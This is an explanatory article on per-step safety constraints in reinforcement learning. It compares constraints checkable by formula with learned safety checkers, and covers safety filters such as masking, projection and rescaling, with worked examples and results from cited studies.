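# Per-step safety constraints in reinforcement learning: checks by formula and learned safety checkers

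## What is a per-step safety constraint?

A per-step safety constraint is a limit that a reinforcement learning agent must respect at every step, not just on average or in total. For example, a robot arm must never exceed the torque its motors can bear, a car must always keep its distance from other vehicles, and a chemical plant must stay below a maximum pressure because exceeding it once can cause an explosion. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives these examples, along with altitude corridors for drones, dose limits in medicine and voltage limits in power grids.

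Some per-step safety constraints have a formula that a computer can evaluate before the agent acts. For the others, engineers usually have to train a function on data so that it classifies an action as acceptable or unacceptable in a given situation. Any function that does this, learned or not, is a safety checker.

### The constrained Markov decision process

Reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program, the *agent*, by trial and error. For example, the agent might control a wheeled robot that carries crates of glass across a warehouse. At each time step, the agent observes the *state*, which here consists of the robot's position and speed, the weight of its load, and where people are standing. It then picks an *action*, such as how hard to drive or brake each wheel. The state then changes, and the agent receives a numerical *reward*, which might be one point per crate delivered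 minus a small amount for each second spent. The *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. One run from the loading bay to the delivery point is an *episode*. A *state-action pair*, written (s, a), is a state together with the action that the agent proposes or takes in it.

Nothing in that reward stops the robot from cornering so fast that the glass breaks. The designer could subtract points for breakage, but a policy that breaks the glass could still earn more reward overall if it saves enough time. A constraint rules out policies that violate it, however much reward they earn.

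The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a reward function, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. For the warehouse robot, let c(s, a) be the jolt to the cargo when the robot takes action a in state s. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep the cost within its limit.

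"Within its limit" can mean several things, which causes much of the difficulty. Altman proved that a CMDP with finitely many states and actions and a limit on expected total cost has an optimal policy that does not change over time, but the policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose a gentle manoeuvre causes a jolt of 0, a fast one causes a jolt of 2 and earns more, and the average jolt may not exceed 1. The best policy chooses between them with equal probability at each step. This is sensible if the limit is meant to reduce wear on the wheels, but if any jolt above 1 breaks the glass, the policy breaks it on half of all steps.

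### Cumulative and instantaneous constraints

A cumulative constraint limits the cost summed or averaged over an episode. Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three forms. Write cₜ for the cost at step t, E for the expected value over episodes, P for probability and T for the number of steps:

- expected discounted sum: E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ ε
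- expected mean: E[(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …) / T] ≤ ε
- probability that the sum reaches a threshold η: P(c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + … ≥ η) ≤ ε

The first two apply to averages over many episodes, so 95 harmless episodes can offset five terrible ones. The third limits how often a terrible episode may occur, but not how terrible it may be.

An instantaneous constraint applies to each step separately:

c(s, a) ≤ ω at every step.

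The limit ω may be a constant, or it may depend on the state, as a speed limit depends on the road. (Liu and colleagues let the cost depend on the next state too, since a jolt is strictly speaking a result of the action. The shorter form treats that result as a property of the pair.)

A three-step example is enough to show that neither kind of constraint implies the other. One constraint limits the mean jolt over an episode to at most 1, and the other limits the jolt at any one step to at most 2.

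| Jolts at the three steps | Mean | Mean budget of 1 | Largest jolt | Per-step limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | 1 | within | 3 | over |
| (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 | over | 1.5 | within |

A robot that drives almost perfectly but smashes its glass cargo at the end violates a per-step constraint, and nothing it does later can undo the damage. If it delivers everything intact but wears itself out faster than its wear limit allows, it violates a cumulative constraint. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes cumulative constraints as "soft" because the agent can recover from one harmful move as long as the total stays under the threshold.

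A per-step limit that holds only in expectation can still be exceeded at individual steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, catalogue seven ways of writing a safety constraint, two families of which look alike. One requires the *expected* cost at each step to stay below the limit, and the other requires the cost itself to stay below it with probability one. Suppose that at some step the jolt is 0 nineteen times out of twenty and 10 the twentieth time. The expected jolt is 0.5, which is under a limit of 2, but one crate in twenty breaks at that step. When people say that a constraint must hold "at every step", they normally mean the probability-one version, and c(s, a) ≤ ω has that meaning here. Wachi and colleagues also point out that this stricter version usually lowers the reward that the agent can earn.

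A cumulative budget can be turned into a per-step limit if costs are never negative and the budget must hold in every episode. The method, which Wachi and colleagues state as a lemma, is to track the remaining budget and require that no step cost more than what is left. If the warehouse robot has a total budget of 3 without discounting, the jolts (0, 0, 3) pass because the whole budget is left at the last step, while the jolts (1.5, 1.5, 1.5) fail at the third step, when nothing is left. Because the limit depends on earlier costs, the same manoeuvre in the same spot may be acceptable early in an episode and unacceptable later. A checker therefore needs the remaining budget as part of the state.

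The two kinds of constraint are equivalent when the cost is never negative, the per-step limit is zero, and the expected total may not exceed zero. If the expected total is zero, no step can have a positive cost (except with probability zero), because no other step could cancel it. Conversely, if every step has zero cost, so does the episode. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this fact to apply standard CMDP algorithms to hard safety requirements. Any other per-step limit ω can be reduced to this case by defining a new cost that equals 1 when c(s, a) exceeds ω and 0 otherwise, and requiring its expected total to be zero.

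Wagner and colleagues observe that most work sets the budget above zero, for instance at 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. They accept a positive budget for things like battery use but reject it when the cost represents collisions, since no number of collisions is acceptable. The equivalence is also less useful in practice than in theory because, by their account, existing algorithms given a budget of zero tend either to keep violating it or to avoid violations by accomplishing very little.

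### Explicit and implicit constraints

Liu, Halev and Liu divide instantaneous constraints into explicit and implicit ones. An *explicit* constraint has a closed-form expression that a program can evaluate numerically for each action. An *implicit* constraint has no accurate closed-form expression because the system is too complex.

The distinction came from telecommunications. A year before the survey, *A Constrained Reinforcement Learning Based Approach for Network Slicing* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2020) used it in dividing a mobile network's capacity among services with different needs. A follow-up, *CLARA* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2021), combines all the kinds of constraint in one problem. A base station has 100 megabits per second to share among video, voice calls and traffic that needs very low delay, and at the start of each one-second slot the agent decides how much each service gets.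 The three shares may not add up to more than 100. This constraint is explicit, and checking it takes two additions and a comparison. The average delay for each type of user must also stay under a limit. That constraint is implicit, because the delay depends on queues and on traffic that has not yet arrived. The problem also has a cumulative constraint on user dissatisfaction, which *CLARA* measures as the share of demand that goes unserved.

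Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) restate the taxonomy in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*. They write that an implicit constraint requires learning a function that checks whether a state-action pair satisfies the requirements.

### What a checker's verdict consists of

Whatever its source, an instantaneous constraint splits the actions available in each state into those that satisfy it and those that violate it. *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* (2024) builds its method on this property. The split also lets us ask whether a single state-action pair satisfies the constraint and get a yes-or-no answer. Under a plain cumulative budget, by contrast, whether a jolt of 3 is acceptable depends on the rest of the episode.

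A function that sorts inputs into two classes is a *binary classifier*. Most classifiers do not produce the verdict directly. They first compute a *score*, here a number between 0 and 1 that should be higher for riskier pairs, and then compare it with a *threshold*. If the score reaches the threshold, the checker rejects the pair. (Some checkers predict the cost itself, the jolt in this case, and compare the prediction with ω. The logic is the same.)

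The checker can make two kinds of error. A *missed violation* is an unsafe pair that it accepts, and a *false alarm* is a safe pair that it rejects. The statistical terms "false positive" and "false negative" are ambiguous here because some authors count "unsafe" as the positive class and others count "safe".

Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Suppose the warehouse robot proposes 1,000 actions, and 20 of them would break the glass. The counts below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

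| Rule | Missed violations (out of 20) | False alarms (out of 980) | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 20 | 0 | 98.0% |
| Reject scores of 0.5 or more | 6 | 10 | 98.4% |
| Reject scores of 0.1 or more | 1 | 120 | 87.9% |

Overall accuracy is a nearly useless measure of safety when violations are rare. A checker that accepts every action is right 98% of the time, while the rule that catches 19 of the 20 dangerous actions has the lowest accuracy of the three. However, 120 of the 139 actions that rule rejects are harmless, and a robot that keeps losing harmless actions may never deliver its crate. The choice of threshold depends on how bad a broken crate is compared with a needless stop, which has to be judged separately from the classifier.

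A verdict alone doesn't stop the agent from taking an unsafe action, so a *safety filter* adds a rule for what happens after a rejection, such as removing the action from the agent's options or replacing it with the nearest acceptable one.

### Safe while learning, or safe once trained

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt a well-known definition in which safe reinforcement learning respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". These are two quite different requirements, because a finished policy can satisfy a constraint that was violated many times during training.

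Many CMDP algorithms satisfy the constraint only once training is over. The most common approach, Lagrangian relaxation, replaces the reward with r(s, a) − λc(s, a), where λ is the weight on the cost. The algorithm raises λ when the measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers it when the cost falls below the limit, so the agent typically finds the limit by exceeding it. The final policy may comply, but by then the warehouse robot has broken a lot of glass.

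This matters less if the agent trains in simulation. Wagner and colleagues say they care about the policy that engineers will deploy, and they assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting that contains the damage. Wachi and colleagues note that training on a fixed set of recorded data has a similar advantage, because the agent does not interact with the real environment while it learns. Neither approach shows that the resulting policy is safe once deployed.

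An agent that has to learn in the real system should be judged by its total number of violations during training, or by that total divided by the number of steps. Liu, Choi and Han (2021) report that *OnSlicing*, another system for sharing out network capacity, had a violation rate of 0.06% during online learning and no violations after learning had converged. That rate is probably acceptable for a video stream but would be hard to defend for a robot that works next to people.

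The lowest violation rate achievable during training depends heavily on whether the constraint is explicit. If a formula identifies the acceptable actions in each state, the agent can choose only among those, and any ordinary learning algorithm then satisfies the constraint from the first step. Liu, Halev and Liu therefore judge that zero violations are achievable for explicit constraints "in most cases". They were much more pessimistic about implicit constraints in 2021, arguing that only a human who watches the agent and blocks bad actions could prevent violations, and that this approach does not scale to complex environments.

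Three years later, Wachi and colleagues say that several methods for unknown costs guarantee safety during training, including some that the earlier survey had found inadequate, two of which Wachi co-authored. These methods model the cost with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction together with its uncertainty, and the agent goes only where the model predicts safety with high confidence. The two surveys disagree less than they seem to, because the guarantee holds only if the agent starts among states already known to be safe and similar states have similar costs.

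## Why can some constraints be checked by a formula and others not?

A program can check an action by formula when the cost function is known, all its inputs are available before the agent acts, and there is enough time to calculate the cost.

Storage capacity, one of the explicit constraints in the survey by Liu and colleagues, meets all three requirements. Suppose a server has 500 gigabytes of disk, 420 are in use, and the agent proposes to store a 60-gigabyte file. The cost is the space in use afterwards, 420 + 60 = 480, which is under the limit. A 90-gigabyte file would bring the total to 510, so the program rejects it. The operating system reports the space in use and the file size in advance, and adding them takes almost no time.

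Network latency is the survey's example of an implicit constraint. It depends on queues, future traffic, where the users are moving and what buildings obstruct the signal, so an agent that assigns 40 megabits per second to video cannot work out the resulting delay in advance. The agent can measure the delay a second later, which is useful for training a checker but too late to stop the action.

### Where implicitness comes from

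Often nobody knows exactly how the system responds to an action. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2025) uses the example of a cart that balances a pole while moving along a track. The action is the force on the cart, and the cart's position and the pole's angle each have a limit. Each limit takes one line to write down, but it applies to where the cart and pole end up after the push, which depends on masses, friction and the motor. With the equations of motion, a program can calculate the next position from the force. Without them, it can't tell which forces respect the limits.

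The problem is easier when only the dynamics are unknown than when the limit is unknown too. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) tests the two cases separately. In one experiment, the form of the constraint is known but the dynamics are not. In another, on simulated robots, both are unknown.

Even a system with known rules can have an uncertain outcome. Researchers often add randomness to Atari video games, a common test for reinforcement learning. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) describes a standard setting that repeats each action for three, four or five frames with equal probability. In the game *Freeway*, where a duck has to cross a busy road, a step that is harmless for three frames may put the duck under a car on the fifth. A checker can handle this by trying all three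 durations. Another common setting gives the game a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action. An action can then repeat for any number of frames, so a checker cannot try every outcome.

Harm can also come long after the action that caused it. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a robot near two vats of acid. The robot looks two squares ahead, so it avoids the closer vat but steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into the other one. A formula for "the robot is in acid" is correct at every step, but it is still false when the robot steps onto the belt, and by the time it becomes true the robot can't escape.

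Finally, some standards exist only in people's judgement. Wachi and colleagues mention language models that developers train to avoid toxic or discriminatory text. A program can read the whole sentence before the user does, but it has no formula for deciding whether the sentence is acceptable. A list of banned words would let many insults through and block a history essay that quotes one of the words. Better sensors or a faster computer would not fix this, because the standard is whatever reasonable readers would object to, and they do not always agree.

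### Three hard cases

The rules of an Atari game are exact, but they are built into an emulator, a program that imitates the old console, and nobody has written them out as equations. By the survey's definition, "no car may hit the duck" is therefore an implicit constraint. Giacobbe and Kroening check it without learning anything. Before each move, their program runs the emulator a few steps ahead and blocks any action from which it finds no safe continuation. If this would block every action, the program lets the agent take the one it had already chosen.

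They wrote 43 safety properties and found that all the trained agents they tested violated 24 of them. One was not to overheat the gun in *Assault*, which only requires holding fire for a moment. They applied the check to two agents with a look-ahead of five steps. Without retraining, both agents satisfied all the "shallow" properties, those whose violations always result from the last ten frames or fewer.

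Computing time limits this method. With n possible actions and a look-ahead of H steps, there are up to nᴴ sequences to try. An Atari game has 18 actions, which makes 5,832 sequences for three steps and almost 1.9 million for five. The program usually tries far fewer, because it starts with the agent's preferred actions and stops when it finds a safe sequence. But in *Bowling* the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw, which is too far ahead for this kind of search. The emulator is as exact in *Bowling* as in the other game, but only the other game's constraint can be checked in practice.

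(The emulator does not define what counts as unsafe, either. Giacobbe and Kroening had to do that themselves, in some cases by writing code that reads the colour of particular pixels on the screen. They say that those rules took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.)

**A formula with a missing input.** In *CLARA*, the network study from the previous section, Liu and colleagues write that latency is hard to formulate mathematically. Yet a simple rule produces it in their simulation. The base station sends packets in the order they arrive and carries anything unsent over to the next second.

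Suppose 10 megabits of video are waiting, the agent gives video 40 megabits per second, and x more megabits arrive during that second. The backlog afterwards is 10 + x − 40, or zero if that is negative. If x is 20, the queue empties. If x is 60, 30 megabits remain, and the last of them waits another 0.75 seconds at the same rate. This calculation is hardly more difficult than the one for disk space, but the agent does not know x when it acts. It sees how many users are active at the start of the second, but not what they will request. A forecast of demand would help, but a better model of the queue would not. If users had to book their traffic a second in advance, the constraint would become explicit.

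In the simulated world of *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies*, a battery loses exactly one percentage point of charge at each step and may not fall below 20%. An agent with 35% left therefore has 15 steps to reach a charging station. Because the drain is constant, a program can check a move by subtraction, counting the steps that would remain after it, even though running flat is a delayed harm. In a real delivery drone, the drain varies with the wind, the load, the cold and the age of the cells, so checking the same 20% limit requires a model of the battery. Similarly, the simulation's obstacles are rectangles with known coordinates, while a real drone has to find obstacles with its sensors.

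*A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization* (Le Digabel and Wild, 2015) concludes that its classification is "not absolute" and depends on what the designer tells the solver. Its example is a function that takes the logarithm of its input x. The requirement that x be positive is trivial to check if the problem description states it; otherwise, it shows up only as a crash when somebody tries a negative number. Similarly, whether a constraint is explicit or implicit depends on the available model, sensors and computing time as well as on the constraint itself.

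### Are probabilistic constraints always implicit?

Limits on the probability of a violation at each step are not always implicit constraints, as a small example can show. These limits have the form P(c(s, a) ≥ η) ≤ ε, where η is the cost threshold and ε is the permitted probability. Liu and colleagues classify all of them as implicit, and Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez repeat this claim.

Let a heater warm a tank so that the next temperature is

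70 + 2a + noise,

where a is the heater setting and the noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The temperature should stay at or below 80. Normal noise has no upper bound, so every setting carries some chance of exceeding 80, however tiny, and a constraint that had to hold with probability one would forbid them all. Suppose the designer instead accepts a chance of at most 5%. The temperature exceeds 80 when the noise exceeds 10 − 2a. Noise of this kind exceeds 1.645 just 5% of the time, so the constraint holds when

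10 − 2a ≥ 1.645, which gives a ≤ 4.18 (rounded).

Checking an action takes one comparison, and the program can do it before the heater switches on. This is an explicit constraint.

The calculation does rely on knowing the slope, 2, and the standard deviation, 1. If either number is wrong, the formula still gives an answer:

| The real tank | Highest setting within the 5% limit | Chance of exceeding 80 at a setting of 4.18 |
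|---|---|---|
| Slope 2, standard deviation 1 | 4.18 | 5% |
| Slope 2, standard deviation 2 | 3.36 | 21% |
| Slope 2.5, standard deviation 1 | 3.34 | 67% |

When the slope or the noise is unknown, there is no number to compare a with, so the constraint is implicit. This is the normal situation in the survey, which covers model-free reinforcement learning, where the agent starts without a model of its environment. The claim therefore reasonably describes the problems Liu and colleagues had in mind. But those constraints are implicit because the model is missing, so a designer who has the model may still be able to use a formula even if the constraint contains a probability. Wachi and colleagues cite work on chance constraints that assumes known linear dynamics, which is the tank example with more variables.

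### Alternatives to learning

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez conclude that an implicit constraint requires a learned function. The survey they draw on says only that the effect of actions calls for "modeling or learning", and several kinds of modelling need no trained checker.

One option is to run a simulator, as Giacobbe and Kroening do. The result is exact for every step simulated, provided that the simulator matches the real system and can start from the current state. An emulator meets both conditions because it is the system the agent acts in. Simulators of physical machines are approximations, and good ones can be slow. *srMO-BO-3GP* (2020), a method for engineering design, handles constraints that can be checked only after a simulation of mechanical stress or fluid flow has finished. That delay is acceptable for an engineer comparing designs but too long for a robot in the middle of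 a turn. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding* describes a way to look 15 steps ahead by replacing the detailed simulator with a compact model of the environment. This is faster, but the compact model is itself learned, so the check depends on learning again.

Formal verification goes further and proves that an action is safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes the usual procedure. For a proposed action, the program calculates a deliberately oversized set that contains every state the system could reach. It accepts the action only if every state in the set is safe and, except at the last step of an episode, offers at least one further action that passes the same test. As long as the model covers everything the real system can do, the checker misses no violations, but it does raise false alarms because some states in the set would never occur.

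The heavy computation can sometimes be done in advance. For their experiments, Krasowski and colleagues calculated a region that the system can always stay inside if controlled properly, so during operation they only had to check whether every reachable state lay in that region. They tested this on a pendulum balanced upright and a simulated drone, and all the verified methods kept both systems safe.

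Checking a constraint by formula requires a model that includes every disturbance and modelling error that matters for safety. Krasowski and colleagues say the approach is not applicable without such a model. They add that designers often weaken the requirement so that it can be met, for instance by not counting unavoidable collisions that other road users cause.

A cheaper option is to calculate with a known worst case. Suppose the engineers do not know the slope of the heater exactly but are sure that it lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and that the standard deviation of the noise is at most 1.5. The worst combination gives

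a ≤ (10 − 1.645 × 1.5) / 2.5 = 3.01.

Every setting from 0 to 3.01 then meets the 5% limit for any true values within those ranges, and the check is explicit again. If the slope is really 2 and the standard deviation 1, this caution rules out more than a quarter of the heating that the 5% limit would allow. If the slope is really 3, outside the range, the chance of exceeding 80 at a setting of 3.01 is 17% even with a standard deviation of 1. The guarantee therefore depends on the accuracy of the data sheet or the measurements behind the range.

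Conservative bounds are also useful when the limit covers a whole episode. A 5% chance of a violation at each step gives a 64% chance of at least one violation in 20 steps, if the noise is independent from step to step. Wachi and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one unsafe step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Allowing a 0.25% chance at each step is therefore enough to keep the chance over all 20 steps below 5%. If the tank starts every step at the same temperature, the highest permitted setting falls from 4.18 to about 3.6.

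None of these methods supplies a standard that exists only in people's judgement. A program can generate a thousand possible replies from a language model, but a person still has to judge which ones are demeaning. The options are then to ask a person every time or to learn from people's past verdicts. For physical systems, learning makes most sense when there is no trustworthy model, the simulator is too slow, or a worst-case bound forbids so much that the agent can't do its job. Even then, it may be enough to learn part of the checker. In the tank example, the slope and the noise could be estimated from measurements and the rest of the formula kept.

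### What the taxonomy leaves out

The word "implicit" covers constraints that have little in common. The latency of a simulated queue, a conveyor belt that leads to acid and an offensive joke all lack a usable formula, but they call for different remedies. Le Digabel and Wild's finer taxonomy distinguishes constraints by whether checking them requires a simulation, whether they appear in the problem description, and whether one can measure the distance to the limit or gets only a yes or a no. This last distinction largely determines how to learn a checker. One can fit a curve to predict a measurement such as a temperature, but a yes or no requires training a classifier.

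Wachi and colleagues compare seven formulations of safety constraints to find out which problems can be rewritten as which others, so that an algorithm for one also solves the other. The formulations differ in whether a constraint bounds an expected value, requires a small probability of violation or must hold with certainty, whether it applies over the whole episode or at each step, and whether its limit is fixed or changes. Wachi and colleagues don't classify constraints by what the agent knows, so they group together methods that require very different amounts of prior knowledge. For example, under a fixed limit that must hold at every step with probability one, they list a method that learns the cost with a neural network, one based on barrier functions and several that use Gaussian processes.

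A designer needs both orderings, because each covers something the other does not. *SafeSlice* (2025) limits the latency of a virtual-reality gaming service both at each step and on average. *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks* (2021) limits a percentile of the latency over a day. Wachi and colleagues treat per-step and average limits as different problems with different algorithms. But the agent in *SafeSlice* observes only the preceding period's traffic when it divides up the network, and it would still not know how much traffic is about to arrive if the limit were rewritten.

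## What happens to the agent's action when a check fails?

A safety filter can mask, replace or project forbidden actions. Masking removes them before the agent chooses. Replacement lets the agent choose first and, if the checker rejects the choice, executes a fallback such as braking to a halt. Projection executes the allowed action nearest to the one the agent proposed. Krasowski and colleagues use these categories for filters whose checks come with a proof, but all three also work with a learned checker, although any violations it misses will get through.

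### Lists and ranges of actions

Suppose the warehouse robot can take a corner slowly, at medium speed or fast, and its policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Masking requires only a yes-or-no verdict from the checker on each action. If the checker rejects the fast turn, the mask sets its probability to zero and divides the other two probabilities by their sum, which gives 0.4 and 0.6.

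Algorithms that estimate a value for each action also need to apply the mask when they update those estimates, because each update depends partly on the value of the best action available in the next state. If the update still includes the fast turn, the algorithm will overrate routes that lead to the corner.

A continuous range has too many actions to check one by one. Even 100 thrust levels for each of a drone's four rotors make 100 million combinations. A rejection also doesn't show which allowed action is nearest. Replacing the rejected action with a fallback avoids the problem because the checker judges only the proposed action, as long as engineers have verified the fallback beforehand. A human overseer, or a classifier trained on the overseer's vetoes, can trigger a replacement without describing the allowed set. Krasowski and colleagues consider a fixed fallback controller the only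 feasible option when calculating the whole allowed set would take too long.

Projection and masking on a continuous range both require knowing where the allowed set ends. For masking, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the full range to fit the allowed one. Their method requires both ranges to be boxes (one interval for each component of the action) with the same centre. If a robot can steer between −10 and 10 degrees but only −6 to 6 is safe at its current speed, the filter multiplies every proposal by 0.6.

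| Proposed angle | Masking by rescaling | Replacement with 0 | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4.8 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 0 | 6 |

Rescaling changes even the harmless proposal of 3 degrees, but it still turns different proposals into different actions. Replacement and projection each leave 3 degrees unchanged but turn 8 and 9 degrees into the same action, which causes problems in training.

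### Finding the nearest allowed action

For example, an action with two components might have to satisfy a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2. The agent proposes (3, 1), which exceeds the limit by 2. The smallest correction subtracts 1 from each component, so the filter executes (2, 0), about 1.41 from the proposal. Subtracting the whole excess from the first component would give (1, 1), which is also allowed but is 2 away from the proposal.

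For any single linear constraint w·a ≤ b, where w is a list of weights, the projection of a forbidden action is

a − ((w·a − b) / (w·w)) w.

Here w is (1, 1) and b is 2, so the fraction is (4 − 2) / 2 = 1. This calculation takes very little compute. It also works when the weights come from data, as in the "safety layer", which learns a linear model of the cost.

Several linear constraints at once generally call for a solver. The task is then a *quadratic program*: minimise a squared distance subject to linear constraints. OptLayer, a 2018 method for robot arms, solves one for every action in the last layer of the policy network. Training through such a layer also requires calculating how the solution shifts when the proposal shifts. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, report that projection slows training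 considerably when actions have many components or the allowed set is not convex. (A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In other sets, two allowed actions can be equally near to the proposal.)

### The softmax layer

Some agents divide up a resource, so their shares must be non-negative and add up to 1. A common solution is a softmax layer, which raises e to the power of each output and divides by the total:

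aᵢ′ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₖ)).

Liu and colleagues describe this step as projecting an arbitrary action to a feasible one, but softmax can change an action that is already allowed. A nearest-point projection would not. It would keep the shares (0.8, 0.2), for example, because they already add up to 1. Softmax turns them into 2.226 / 3.447 and 1.221 / 3.447, or about (0.65, 0.35).

This does little harm if the layer is there from the start of training, because the network can learn to compensate. To allocate (0.8, 0.2), its two outputs must differ by ln 4, as in (1.386, 0). It can't allocate a share of exactly zero, though it can get arbitrarily close. Adding the layer to a finished policy that already produces valid shares would be a mistake, since it would change nearly all of them.

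### Mapping and redrawing

Softmax maps every possible output into the allowed set. *Normalizing flows* extend this idea to other constraints. A flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns a simple probability distribution, such as a Gaussian, into a more complicated one.

*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* builds the functions by hand, one per constraint, for allowed regions shaped like boxes, spheres or ellipsoids. The functions run without a solver. If two constraints conflict, the action satisfies the one whose function comes last, so the designer can put the most important constraint last.

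Brahmanage and colleagues train a network to do the mapping. Before the agent starts learning, they feed the network random numbers and train it on a loss with two terms. One penalizes the total violation of the resulting actions, multiplied by 1,000, and the other spreads the actions out to cover the allowed set. An earlier flow method had to learn from a large sample of allowed actions, which is hard to produce when the constraints are complicated. The new method needs only a measure of how far each action exceeds the limits. On several benchmarks it produced less than a tenth of the violations of earlier methods, with similar or better returns. The network can still output forbidden actions, which Brahmanage and colleagues project onto the allowed set, so their method still needs a solver.

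The acceptance-rejection method needs only a yes-or-no verdict on each action, even when actions are continuous. The program draws an action from the policy, checks it, and draws again until one passes. The accepted actions follow the same distribution that a mask would give. If each draw passes with probability p, the method takes 1/p draws on average, which is 2 when half the draws pass and 100 when 1% do. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) notes that the method can get stuck when few draws pass, and adds a second training objective to raise the acceptance rate.

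*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Normalizing Flow Policies* points out that redrawing can also bias learning. Many algorithms adjust a policy using the gradient of the logarithm of the chosen action's probability. In the cornering example, the policy proposes the medium turn with probability 0.3 and half of all proposals pass the check, so the robot executes that turn with probability 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The logarithm of this probability is log 0.3 − log 0.5, and the second term also changes as the policy changes. An algorithm that uses only log 0.3 therefore follows the wrong gradient.

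### Vanishing gradients

Projection creates a different difficulty, because the agent can get stuck on the boundary when the best action is inside the limit. Suppose the constraint is again a₁ + a₂ ≤ 2 and the best action is (0.5, 0.5). The agent proposes (3, 1) and the filter executes (2, 0). If training lowers both components a little, to (2.9, 0.9), the filter still executes (2, 0), so the reward is the same. If training moves the proposal to (2.9, 1.1), the filter executes (1.9, 0.1), which is slightly better. Small improvements of this kind lead the agent to propose (2, 2), which the filter changes to (1, 1), the best action on the boundary. To improve further, the agent would have to lower both components together, but no small step in that direction changes what the filter executes.

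Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this many-to-one mapping "action aliasing". Its effect depends on where the filter sits. If the filter is the last layer of the policy, the gradient is exactly zero in the blocked direction. If it is part of the environment, the gradient in that direction depends on the *critic*, a second network that estimates the long-term reward of each action. A perfect critic would be flat in that direction too, but a real critic's errors may leave enough slope for the agent to escape. In their experiments, aliasing did more damage when the filter was part of the policy. They also prove that the two arrangements produce identical updates for algorithms whose critic rates only states, such as A2C.

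The problem is worse at corners. If neither component may be negative, (3, 1), (3, 0.5) and (4, 0) all become (2, 0), and small changes to the proposal (3, 0.5) do not change the result.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction from the reward. With a weight of 1, proposing (3, 1) lowers the reward by 2 and proposing (2.9, 0.9) lowers it by 1.62, so the agent again has a reason to move towards the limit. A fixed penalty would be the same for both proposals. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which proportional penalties often beat fixed ones. When the filter is part of the policy, a penalty in the reward cannot restore the missing gradient, so Markgraf and colleagues train a separate critic to predict future penalties. With suitable remedies, making the filter part of the policy matched or outperformed the other arrangement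 across a range of tasks.

### Which action to store

After each step, the algorithm records the state, action, reward and next state. When the filter has changed (3, 1) into (2, 0), the designer has to decide which action to record. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options: the proposed action, the proposed action with a penalty, the executed action, or both the penalised proposal and the executed action as separate records.

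*On-policy* algorithms learn only from actions that the current policy chose, so storing the proposed action suits them better, because the policy never chose the executed action, (2, 0). *Off-policy* algorithms can also learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose, so they can store the executed action and treat the filter as an expert.

Confusing the proposed action with the executed one can cause errors. Liu and colleagues warn that projecting the actions of a Gaussian policy can bias the gradient. But Markgraf and colleagues cite a proof that the gradient estimate is unbiased if it combines the value of the executed action with the probability of the proposed one.

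### Training with the filter on

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested whether an agent does better if the filter also runs during training. In their simulation, a Crazyflie, a small drone, had to fly a figure of eight in five seconds. The position limits were 5% tighter than the figure, so following it perfectly would break them. Each of the 250 steps earned up to one point. At every step, the filter used a model of the drone to plan 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead and changed the proposed action as little as possible so that a safe route remained.

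The filtered training combined three changes. The filter corrected every action, the reward included a penalty of α times the squared correction, and each episode began in a state from which the filter could find a safe route. The researchers trained every version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
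|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| Ordinary, 0.1 penalty per violation | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
| Filtered, α = 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 14.6 ms |
| Filtered, α = 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| Filtered, α = 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |
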